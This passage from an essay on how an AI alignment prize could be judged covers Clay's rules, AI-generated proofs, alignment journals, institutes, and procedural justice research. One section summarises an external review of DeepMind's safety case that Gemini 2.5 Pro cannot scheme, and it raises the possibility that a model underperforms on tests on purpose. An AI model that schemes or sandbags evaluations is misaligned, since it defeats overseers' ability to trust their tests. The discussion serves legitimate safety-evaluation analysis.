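| Entrant makes a case, then one team attacks | 7.2 | 2 | 78% |
| Entrant makes a case, then three independent teams attack | 7.2 | 0.02 | Over 99% |

The last figure is far too optimistic to rely on. If 5 of the 100 unsound entries had a flaw that no critic knew how to look for, and were as easy to defend as sound ones, about 4 of them would win and the share would fall to 64%.

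The shifting rule is the most useful of the four, but the entrant should still lose if the judges remain in serious doubt at the end. The standard of proof determines how much doubt is serious. Khvalei, writing about corruption in international arbitration, reports that most tribunals used the balance of probabilities, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. That standard is too low for a prize whenever a false award would do more harm than a missed solution. The sponsor should publish its standard before entries open, with examples of evidence short of proof that would meet it.

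A critic can sometimes justify doubt without a specific objection. If nearly all past entries have failed, judges have reason to distrust a new one even before anyone finds a flaw in it. But a critic who says only that advanced AI is dangerous by default gives the judges no reason to think worse of this entry than of any other, and the entrant should not have to keep answering that general point.

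Shin's model helps judges weigh claims that neither side has proved. Suppose a claim about an existing AI model is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the entrant, who has full access to the model, could prove it 80% of the time. If it is false, an outside critic could disprove it only 30% of the time. Neither side would produce a proof 20% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false, so the lack of proof makes the odds 7 to 2 against the claim. The judges should hold the lack of proof against whichever side was better placed to provide it, which is usually the developer when the claim is about the developer's own models.

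The same reasoning applies when a developer refuses to allow a test. Courts and arbitrators sometimes infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case, and an alignment panel could do the same. It should first offer to examine the material in confidence, because the developer may be protecting a real trade secret or the details may be dangerous to publish. Khvalei thinks that standards of proof based on the adversarial model work badly in corruption cases, perhaps because both parties may want to hide a bribe. Similarly, if only the entrant and a competitor using the same method know about a flaw, the panel cannot rely on either to reveal it and will have to order its own tests.

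## Independent institutes as judges

A panel that orders its own tests needs engineers to run them and a secure place where a developer will let them handle an unreleased model. A panel convened for one prize would have to arrange both from scratch, and it would disband after the vote. A standing institute can keep engineers on staff and negotiate access once for many entries. It would also still exist if someone found a flaw in the winning method two years later.

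An institute can learn how good its own judgments are. If it regularly tests its staff on models with planted flaws, it will know after a few years which kinds of flaws they miss. It also has a reason to be careful, because a careless verdict would make people distrust its later ones. But it has to pay salaries every month, which can give it a reason to please the sponsor in the hope of being hired again.

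A prize foundation, a research journal, an outside review team or a government body could each judge an alignment prize. There is a working example of each, though none has yet had to decide whether someone has solved alignment.

### The Clay rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, founded in 1998 with money from the businessman Landon Clay, awards the Millennium Prizes. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), nobody can submit a solution to it directly. The route to the money is longer:

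1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution.
2. Mathematicians examine it for at least two years.
3. The institute decides whether mathematicians around the world generally accept it, on evidence such as articles by independent researchers, conferences and other awards.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.
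5. The committee reports, and the institute decides whether to pay.

The institute's own judges therefore examine a proof only after referees and any interested mathematicians have had two years to look for errors in it. The institute hardly has to choose between rival experts, because it waits until they agree. With an alignment claim, that agreement could take decades. Yudkowsky and Christiano might never both accept the same method, and the institute would then have nothing to examine.

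The wait helps only to the extent that outside researchers read the entries during it. In the earlier voting example, 9 sound and 100 unsound entries passed the screen. If researchers find the fatal flaw in 10% of the remaining unsound entries each month, about 8 of the 100 survive after 24 months (100 × 0.9²⁴), so a surviving entry is 53% likely to be sound. If few people read the entries and the monthly rate is only 2%, about 62 unsound entries survive and the likelihood drops to 13%. Clay can count on readers because its problems are famous. The sponsor of an alignment prize might have to pay for them, and two years is a long time to wait if developers are releasing more capable systems in the meantime.

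The institute keeps almost all discretion. It may consult its scientific advisory board but need not follow the advice. Its decisions are final, it gives no reasons, and its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years. It may reconsider a refusal if new information emerges, but only after another two years. The prize rules also set no conflict-of-interest test for the special committee. Mathematicians have put up with all this, perhaps because they can read a proof and judge it themselves. Most people who would rely on an alignment verdict can't judge the work themselves, so they would need to see the reasons.

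### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed within a finite time (a blowup). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which gives a proof that a blowup can happen.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had started using an unreleased model on all six open problems a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI said the computing cost millions of dollars. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from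 the ones before.

Whether the result answers the official question depends on whether the question allows an outside force to push the fluid. The official statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, gives four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows last forever, and two require a proof that they can break down. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the breakdown versions allow an outside force, such as stirring. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and such a force drives it. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the company says it has proved both breakdown versions, statements C and D in the official text.

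The result therefore appears to qualify, though it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. That is at least as hard to prove, because a blowup without a force would also settle the official problem. A mathematician who cares mainly about the unforced case could say that OpenAI answered the easier question, but Fefferman decided long ago that the easier question was enough. Anyone who writes the terms of an alignment prize will make similar choices without knowing which entries those terms will let in.

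Three days after the claim, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried".

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, but the rules have no procedure for claiming, so Clay could evaluate the proof anyway. It would then have to decide whose proof it is. The rules provide for an award to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, but have no provision for a solver that is a company's AI system.

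### The dispute over credit

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked together for nearly a year on closely related problems. They released their own results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked the company whether its model had seen them. By his account, OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked about training. He said he was making no accusation.

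OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and it recognised their priority on the Euler equations, a related problem. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Later it said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to check this. Alpöge's employer is OpenAI's main rival, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

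Under its rules, Clay pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it can mention the earlier author in the citation or recommend including them in the award. But Buckmaster was asking about unpublished drafts, and OpenAI's system reached its proof on 5 September, three days before he and Alpöge released anything. Clay cannot make OpenAI hand over its records, and if it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may award no prize. An institute that judges developers' alignment claims would do better to require access to such records as a condition of entry.

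Clay has had trouble over credit before, with a single human solver. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which Clay has awarded a prize. He posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. When Clay awarded him the $1 million in 2010, he refused it, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did.

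By December 2026 Clay had awarded nothing for Navier–Stokes. A paper on OpenAI's website does not normally start Clay's two-year waiting period. Even if a journal had published the proof on the last day of 2026, Clay could not make an award before the end of 2028.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force, but left out a data file that readers need to check a key step. On the same day Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called it the most classical and compelling of its challenges. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Clay had still not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize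 money, and its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

### What the computer checked

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. Two organisations that support Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

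This meant that people no longer had to check whether each step follows, which is the most laborious part of judging. They still had to check what the computer had proved. Lean checks exactly the statement that someone typed, so a slightly wrong definition results in a valid proof of something else. For the Riemann hypothesis, the certifiers could compare Alpöge's statement with one in the shared library.

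Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who studied the paper believing that a computer had checked its argument was mistaken.

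OpenAI's next claim shows how much a published computer check can reduce the need to trust the judges. On 26 October it said that its model had proved half of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page written proof secret and convened five outside physicists to assess it. Two weeks later they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. A committee picked by the claimant would normally persuade nobody, but this one published about a million lines of code, so anyone who doubts the five physicists can rerun the check and read the statement themselves.

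Advice has less force without such a check. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter protesting the industry's rush to solve mathematical problems. OpenAI then helped set up an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged AI companies to publish their results promptly. OpenAI drew on this advice when it released 722 manuscripts early in October, but less than three weeks later it withheld the Yang–Mills proof.

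Formalizing an alignment theorem in Lean would also save the judges from checking the algebra, but they would still face disputes like the one over what corrigibility means. Alignment has no library of definitions that both camps accept. A sponsor could commission one before announcing a prize, and any definition the camps could not agree on would show where the judges were going to disagree.

### A journal for alignment research

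A prize on Clay's model needs a journal to organise the first round of criticism. The Alignment Journal, which announced its boards in 2026 and opened for submissions that October, is an obvious candidate. Its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. Until the journal adopts a formal governance system, they set policy, decide which papers to accept and appoint new editors by consensus. A senior editor usually recruits another researcher to lead the review of a paper, while the full board handles appeals and contentious cases.

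The editors come from different parts of the field. Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, looks for mathematical guarantees about safe agents. Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind and teaches at Stanford. The seven-member advisory board includes Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who works on OpenAI's safety team. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but they can see the whole editorial process.

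If the board awarded a prize by consensus, its rule would be close to unanimity, which missed most sound entries in the earlier calculation. Editors who talk until they agree would probably miss fewer, though some might only be giving in to the most stubborn.

The journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. Under one schedule in its plans, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. The reviewer earns another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The pay doesn't depend on whether the reviewer likes the paper, but the editor may decide which reviews are excellent, so a reviewer who suspects that the editor favours a paper has some reason to be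 gentle.

The feature most worth copying is the summary published with each accepted paper, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Clay would give no explanation. However, authors who cannot agree with the reviewer on the wording may withdraw the paper, and the editor is expected to look for a compromise. An author with an important paper could therefore threaten to withdraw it to get the criticism softened, although reviewers and authors had very little conflict in a trial at a 2025 conference. A prize should let the judges publish their reasons even if the entrant disagrees.

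Authors appeal to the board that oversaw the original decision. Complaints about an editor can go to an ombudsman, a role filled by an adviser so that someone without a conflict hears them. The announcement of the boards has no rule on when an editor should step aside, for instance from a paper by a colleague at Google DeepMind. The earlier plans deal more with smaller conflicts, such as editors overpaying reviewers they know, and would normally let authors suggest at most one reviewer. A sponsor that relied on the journal would have to add terms like those Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for NeurIPS.

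Philanthropic money pays for the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, covered the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more, and NTT Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, provides in-kind support. None of these supporters is a leading AI developer, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

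The journal would also turn away many entries that a prize might attract. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or benchmark disappeared, and they decline without review any training technique that lacks a principled basis and rests mainly on performance. They might decline Anthropic's experiment on ten known failures. But the journal invites refutations and counterexamples, and a prize with a waiting period needs people to write them.

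### Six reviewers and a safety case

An outside review team can set its own questions, while journal referees mostly work from what authors send them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people with expertise in system safety, AI governance and machine learning examined an argument that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's authors came from City St George's, University of London, and two non-profits, SaferAI and Arcadia Impact.

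DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said a model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as skillfully as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

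Many of their findings concerned missing information. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had only published it as research.

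They also attacked the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required any skill at hiding. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital is a poor one because its loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage.

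Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The reviewers concluded that the argument was too weak for a decision with such high stakes, not that the model was dangerous. They added that the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

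Their advice to future reviewers would also suit prize judges. Reviewers should obtain a precise claim, a description of the system and its surroundings, and a statement of how long the argument remains valid. Each reviewer should work out how harm could occur before reading the developer's analysis or conferring with the others. They should then build the best case they can against the claim. Developers should disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain what it is for, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions where possible.

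Without such access, a review team cannot tell whether the developer never did an analysis or just never published it. Barrett and colleagues say that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for what was missing. Their review took about four person-months, so reviewing all 109 entries that passed the screen in the earlier example would take about 36 person-years. A sponsor could realistically commission such reviews only for finalists. The team also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, as a check on the developer's bias, so a sponsor should use such a team as the critic and give the votes to someone else.

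### A government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has the access that Barrett and colleagues lacked, because developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute has its own technical staff, and taxpayers fund it, so no developer could close it by withdrawing a grant. But a developer that disliked a verdict could stop sharing its models.

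The institute has never claimed the authority a prize judge would need. When launching it in 2023, the government said the institute was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any AI system as safe. A verdict that someone had solved alignment would go well beyond calling a single system safe.

The institute would also be judging a field it works in. It does alignment research and funds other people's through the Alignment Project, so some entrants would probably be its own grantees. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business. These gifts are public and do not pay for the institute's tests of models, but a developer that lost a prize to OpenAI would certainly cite them when disputing the result.

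Staff move between the institute and AI developers because developers employ so many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Geoffrey Irving led teams at DeepMind and OpenAI before he became the institute's chief scientist, and he has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment. Jade Leung also worked at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer. The Alignment Journal expects that most people at the institute could not accept payment for reviewing papers. Because their salaries are fixed, the size of the fee would not influence their verdicts, but the hope of a better-paid job at a developer still could.

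Ministers can change the purpose of the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. The government oversees the institute but also wants investment from the companies the institute tests, and one of the largest, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. This doesn't show that any minister has altered a technical finding. In Washington, Collin Burns headed the equivalent body for less than a week.

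The success of the AES competition suggests that a government agency can judge well when it has no entry of its own and lets everyone attack the candidates in public. The British institute could run tests on an unreleased model, publish the results that are safe to share, and leave the vote to a panel that ministers did not appoint.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the judges | What they can examine | How a loser can object |
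|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Its founder's endowment | The institute | Published proofs | No appeal, but it may reconsider after new information and two more years |
| Alignment Journal | Philanthropic funds, with help in kind from a company | The senior editors | The paper and any data the authors share | Appeal to the full board, or complain to an ombudsman |
| Barrett and colleagues | No funder named | The team formed for the project | Published documents and one clarification | Comment on a draft |
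| AI Security Institute | Taxpayers, with outside donors to its research fund | The government | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Probably only a court challenge to whether the decision was lawful |

These organisations are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Irving and Christiano both advise the Alignment Journal. Christiano also worked at OpenAI, launched the testing effort that became METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced models) and was head of AI safety at the US government's institute. If a sponsor asked several of these organisations about one entry and they agreed, their agreement might owe much to the influence of a few people.

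### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

A developer's money can do much damage to a research institute, as the non-profit Epoch AI learned in January 2025. In November 2024 Epoch had announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to make it, and the best models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

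In January a contractor for Epoch complained on an online forum that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also turned out to have access to most of the problems and their solutions, so readers could now wonder whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of Mechanize, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before completing its own evaluation.

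No evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the lower score, including that OpenAI's test had used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December. But an institute exists partly to determine for outsiders whether a discrepancy like this is innocent, and the secret contract had made Epoch less able to do so.

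Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. This is a much better safeguard than a verbal promise. If a model can solve 25% of such problems without having seen the answers, it has less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer out of 50 equally hard ones. A much lower score on the withheld problems than on the rest would therefore be strong evidence that the model had seen the other answers.

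An institute that judges an alignment prize may have to take money from developers, who have most of it. The institute should name every funder before work begins and refuse any contract that forbids this disclosure. It should also own its tests and keep enough of them secret from every funder to detect a model that has trained on the rest.

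## When a verdict is accepted

An institute can keep its tests secret from every funder and reach the right verdict, yet few people may believe it. Suppose a panel decides that a method does not work. The verdict is correct if the method doesn't work. It deserves acceptance if competent judges with no stake examined the evidence properly, which gives other people good reason to rely on them. It is accepted if people who wanted the other result go along with it. "Legitimacy" can mean either that a verdict deserves acceptance or that it is accepted, but below it means the latter.

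A careful panel's verdict deserves acceptance even when it is wrong because of a false belief that everyone in the field shares. Nobody should rely on a panel of the entrant's friends, though it may happen to be right.

Acceptance also means something different to each audience. Entrants accept a refusal when they stop contesting it, and perhaps improve the method and enter again. Rival researchers accept an award when they build on the winning work. Developers accept it by adopting the method, possibly at some cost, and governments may do so by writing the method into rules. Most of the public will never read the verdict and will hear about it from people they already trust.

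### What a fair hearing achieves

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began to test how procedures affect people's reactions to a decision. They distinguished control over the result from process control, which is control over the evidence and arguments the judge hears. The parties in an adversary trial give up control over the result but keep process control. A prize entrant who can present evidence and answer critics is in much the same position.

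Diamond and Zeisel's (1977) review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975) describes an experiment in which participants were accused of business espionage in an imaginary case. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent and some had no information either way. They went through either an adversary trial or an inquisitorial one, in which the court gathers the evidence itself, and then heard a verdict. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when offered several procedures.

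Thibaut and Walker then separated three features of the adversary trial: a second lawyer, a lawyer who takes the client's side, and a lawyer whom the client chooses. Each feature raised the satisfaction of the accused by about the same amount, but only the second lawyer made a difference to observers. Diamond and Zeisel objected that the inquisitorial trials were sometimes "only parodies of the real world", because European courts also let lawyers for both sides contest the evidence.

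Real disputes show a similar desire to be heard. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey tried to reduce its court backlog by sending small car-accident cases to a quick, non-binding arbitration hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because people took the hearing instead. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. In federal arbitration in nine states, litigants' acceptance of the award was more closely linked to whether they thought the procedure was fair (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

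Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who led the next decade of this research, argued that people value a hearing partly because it shows them where they stand in a group. People look for neutral procedures, trustworthy decision-makers and respectful treatment. MacCoun mentions a Los Angeles case in which city councillors visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against his client. An appeals court held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. An entrant whose work the prize judge has plainly not read has the same grievance, even if the rejection is correct.

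The arbitration figures measure whether people *thought* the procedure was fair, and losers are less likely to think so. Researchers in Sweden separated the effect of the procedure from the effect of the result in 27 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In some, a school class received about $290 and had to choose between giving it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party, while the researchers varied how the class decided. Getting the preferred result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. It rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives made the decision. In another experiment, 1,001 Swedish adults considered a local ban on begging and were not significantly more willing to accept the result if residents had voted on it than if the council had decided.

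The Swedish experiments concerned decisions that affect many people at once, while the arbitrations settled each litigant's own case. Prize entrants resemble the litigants, so a proper hearing will probably help them accept the verdict. Developers, governments and the public are more like the Swedish participants, so procedure alone will probably do much less to make them accept it.

An adversarial hearing may also please winners more than losers. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' opinions of adversarial procedure depended heavily on who won, while their opinions of inquisitorial procedure did not. Thibaut and Walker themselves later recommended inquisitorial procedures for disputes about truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that anyone can separate the two in practice, and a dispute over an alignment prize is both, because the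 entrants disagree about a fact and want the same money.

Fair procedure does less to make people accept a verdict when they have strong moral convictions. MacCoun cites research by Linda Skitka in which deeply held moral beliefs predicted acceptance of court and legislative decisions better than judgments of fairness did. Someone who thinks a false award could help to kill everyone is unlikely to accept one just because the judges listened politely. MacCoun also warns that the desire for a fair hearing leaves people open to manipulation. For example, a sponsor could give every entrant a polite, hour-long hearing before a panel that had already decided.

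### A panel from one camp

People also have to believe that the judges are experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked a large, representative sample of American adults about imaginary scientists. *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010) describes one question, in which a friend wants to know whether a scientist who wrote a book on climate change is a trustworthy expert. The scientist has a doctorate from a major university, teaches at another and belongs to the National Academy of Sciences.

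The answers depended on whether the scientist's position matched the respondent's outlook. Kahan and colleagues compared "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility, with "hierarchical individualists", who favour traditional authority and individual freedom. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the climate scientist as an expert if he said the risk was high, and 86% of hierarchical individualists did if he said it was low. When a scientist said carrying concealed guns was very risky, 80% of egalitarian communitarians considered him an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists.

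People may stop trusting a judge's credentials once the judge votes against their side. If all six judges come from the camp that expects ordinary research to solve alignment, the other camp can easily conclude that the judges were never experts on the hard part. Critics of the AI Alignment Awards panel doubted its judges before it had decided anything.

A fairer hearing may not fix this. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports experiments on decisions by an authority from another group. Fair procedure affected whether people accepted the decision only if the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. MacCoun also reports that procedure matters less to people who identify strongly with a subgroup and weakly with the larger group. A researcher more loyal to a camp than to the field as a whole would fit that description.

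A panel with judges from both camps gives each side someone it already recognises. A vote for an award will persuade sceptics most if it comes from a judge they respected beforehand, although they may change their minds about that judge afterwards. The sponsor should therefore ask prominent people in each camp to endorse the panel publicly before entries arrive, when they don't know whom the verdict will favour. They can still reject the verdict later, but they will have to explain what changed.

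Kahan and colleagues studied the public's views on political subjects, and alignment researchers may be better than the public at separating competence from agreement. Expert agreement may also still be useful. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, argues that telling people about a scientific consensus has mostly not polarised them further, although cultural cognition theory predicts that it should. Broad agreement across the field would probably persuade more people than any panel could.

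### Harrison and the Board of Longitude

Rethink Priorities cites the British longitude rewards as an engineering prize with a clear "victory state". Even so, the judges and the leading claimant argued for more than ten years about whether he had won.

In 1714 an Act of Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. The judges, later known as the Board of Longitude, included politicians, naval officers and professors of astronomy and mathematics. The Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", but did not define the phrase.

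A navigator who knows the time at home can compare it with local time to find the longitude. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a two-minute error in the time puts the longitude off by half a degree. John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent decades building timekeepers that would stay accurate on a moving ship. Many astronomers preferred to work out the time at home from the moon's position among the stars, using printed tables.

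William Harrison took his father's fourth timekeeper, a large watch, to Jamaica in 1761. After allowing for its usual daily drift, the Harrisons calculated that it had lost about five seconds in 81 days. The Board wanted another trial because nobody had agreed on that allowance in advance and Jamaica's longitude was uncertain. In 1764 William sailed with the watch to Barbados. Nevil Maskelyne had gone ahead to measure the island's longitude and test the lunar method, and William complained that Maskelyne had an interest in the result. The watch was wrong by about 39 seconds, roughly a third of the error allowed for the full reward.

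The Board agreed that the watch had been accurate enough, but doubted that one watch made the method practicable. In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act under which Harrison would get £10,000 once he had explained the mechanism and handed over his timekeepers, and the rest when it was clear that more watches like it could be made. Maskelyne had become Astronomer Royal that February, which gave him a seat on the Board.

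Harrison explained the watch and received the first half of the prize. Maskelyne then tested it at Greenwich for ten months and reported that nobody could rely on it to find longitude to within a degree on a six-week voyage. The Board asked for two more watches. Harrison and his son made one. George III had it tested at his private observatory in 1772, and the Harrisons petitioned Parliament. In 1773, when Harrison was 80, Parliament voted him £8,750, but the Board never awarded him the full prize.

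Harrison blamed Maskelyne, and Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) made his account famous. Maskelyne promoted the rival method, sat among the judges and wrote the most damaging report. The demand for copies of the watch became explicit only after it had passed the test voyage described in the original Act.

Historians such as Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt have defended the Board. It had paid Harrison more than £4,000 in instalments while he worked, and Maskelyne was not claiming a reward. A single watch that had taken years to make, and that only its maker understood, could not meet a navy's needs. The lunar method was cheaper to distribute, and later navigators used both methods.

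The Board's worry about copies was reasonable, but it should have stated the requirement before the first voyage. It should also have had someone other than Maskelyne test the watch. His report may have been honest, but Harrison had good reason to distrust it, and more measurements by Maskelyne would not have changed that.

### Devices that help, and what they cost

Finalizing the rules before entries arrived would have removed Harrison's strongest complaint. But the sponsor then cannot adapt to entries it failed to imagine, so it may have to pay for a result it does not value or refuse a solution in an unexpected form. It could let entrants ask for clarifications until a set date, publish the answers and change nothing afterwards.

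Written reasons show a losing entrant that someone read the work. MacCoun describes a survey of 996 people who had lost their jobs, in which how employers treated them at dismissal predicted lawsuits better than how much money they could expect to win. At two days per entry, writing reasons for the 109 entries that passed the screen in the earlier example would take 218 days, roughly a working year for one person. Reasons also teach later entrants what the judges like to hear, and the panel may have to withhold details that are dangerous to publish. The panel could give most entrants one page naming the decisive flaw and write full reasons for finalists.

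Published dissents show the losing side that the panel heard its argument, and they give later critics a starting point. They also make the award easier to attack, and a judge who knows that a dissent will be public may write it to please their own camp. A judge who hopes to work for a developer may prefer not to write one. The sponsor should publish dissents anyway, because people who rely on an award need to know the best argument against it.

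An appeal gives the losing side a way to correct mistakes. Tyler's *What is procedural justice* (1988) lists opportunities for error correction among seven things by which people judge legal procedures. The journal's ombudsman and Clay's power to reconsider are weak forms of appeal. A stronger form can raise the number of false awards. In the screened pool of 9 sound and 100 unsound entries, a panel that needs four votes out of five makes about 6.6 sound awards and 0.7 unsound ones. If every rejected entrant gets a second, independent panel under the same rule, there are about 8.4 sound awards and 1.3 unsound ones, and the share of sound awards falls from 91% to 86%. A second panel would also use up scarce judges. The sponsor could limit entrants' appeals to procedural errors and new evidence, and let critics appeal against awards on the merits. If a second independent panel had to approve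 every award, almost all awards would be sound, but only about 4.9 sound entries would win.

Staged payment splits the money between an early result and later confirmation. A sponsor might pay a third when the panel approves a method, a third when an outside team reproduces the results, and the rest after the method has survived two years of attacks. Entrants with little money may be unable to wait, and entrants will feel tricked by later conditions that the sponsor didn't announce at the start. Rethink Priorities notes that a large prize that pays out little may hurt the field's reputation. This risk could put judges under pressure to find a winner, and partial payments give them an alternative to a full award.

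A power to withdraw an award matters most when a flaw appears after the vote. But winners cannot plan around money that the sponsor may reclaim, and a sponsor could use the power to punish a winner who criticises it. The sponsor can separate the money from the endorsement, so that the winner keeps the money unless there was fraud, but the panel can withdraw its finding as soon as it learns of a serious flaw. The sponsor then has to pay people to keep watching for flaws and remain available to act on them for years after the award.

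### When a developer cites the award

These devices are mainly for people who think a verdict was unfair. An alignment award could also be dangerous if a developer accepts it too eagerly. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They found that all the frameworks contain safety claims, and that the companies use many of these claims to justify releases. A prize for "solving alignment" would be very useful to cite in such a framework.

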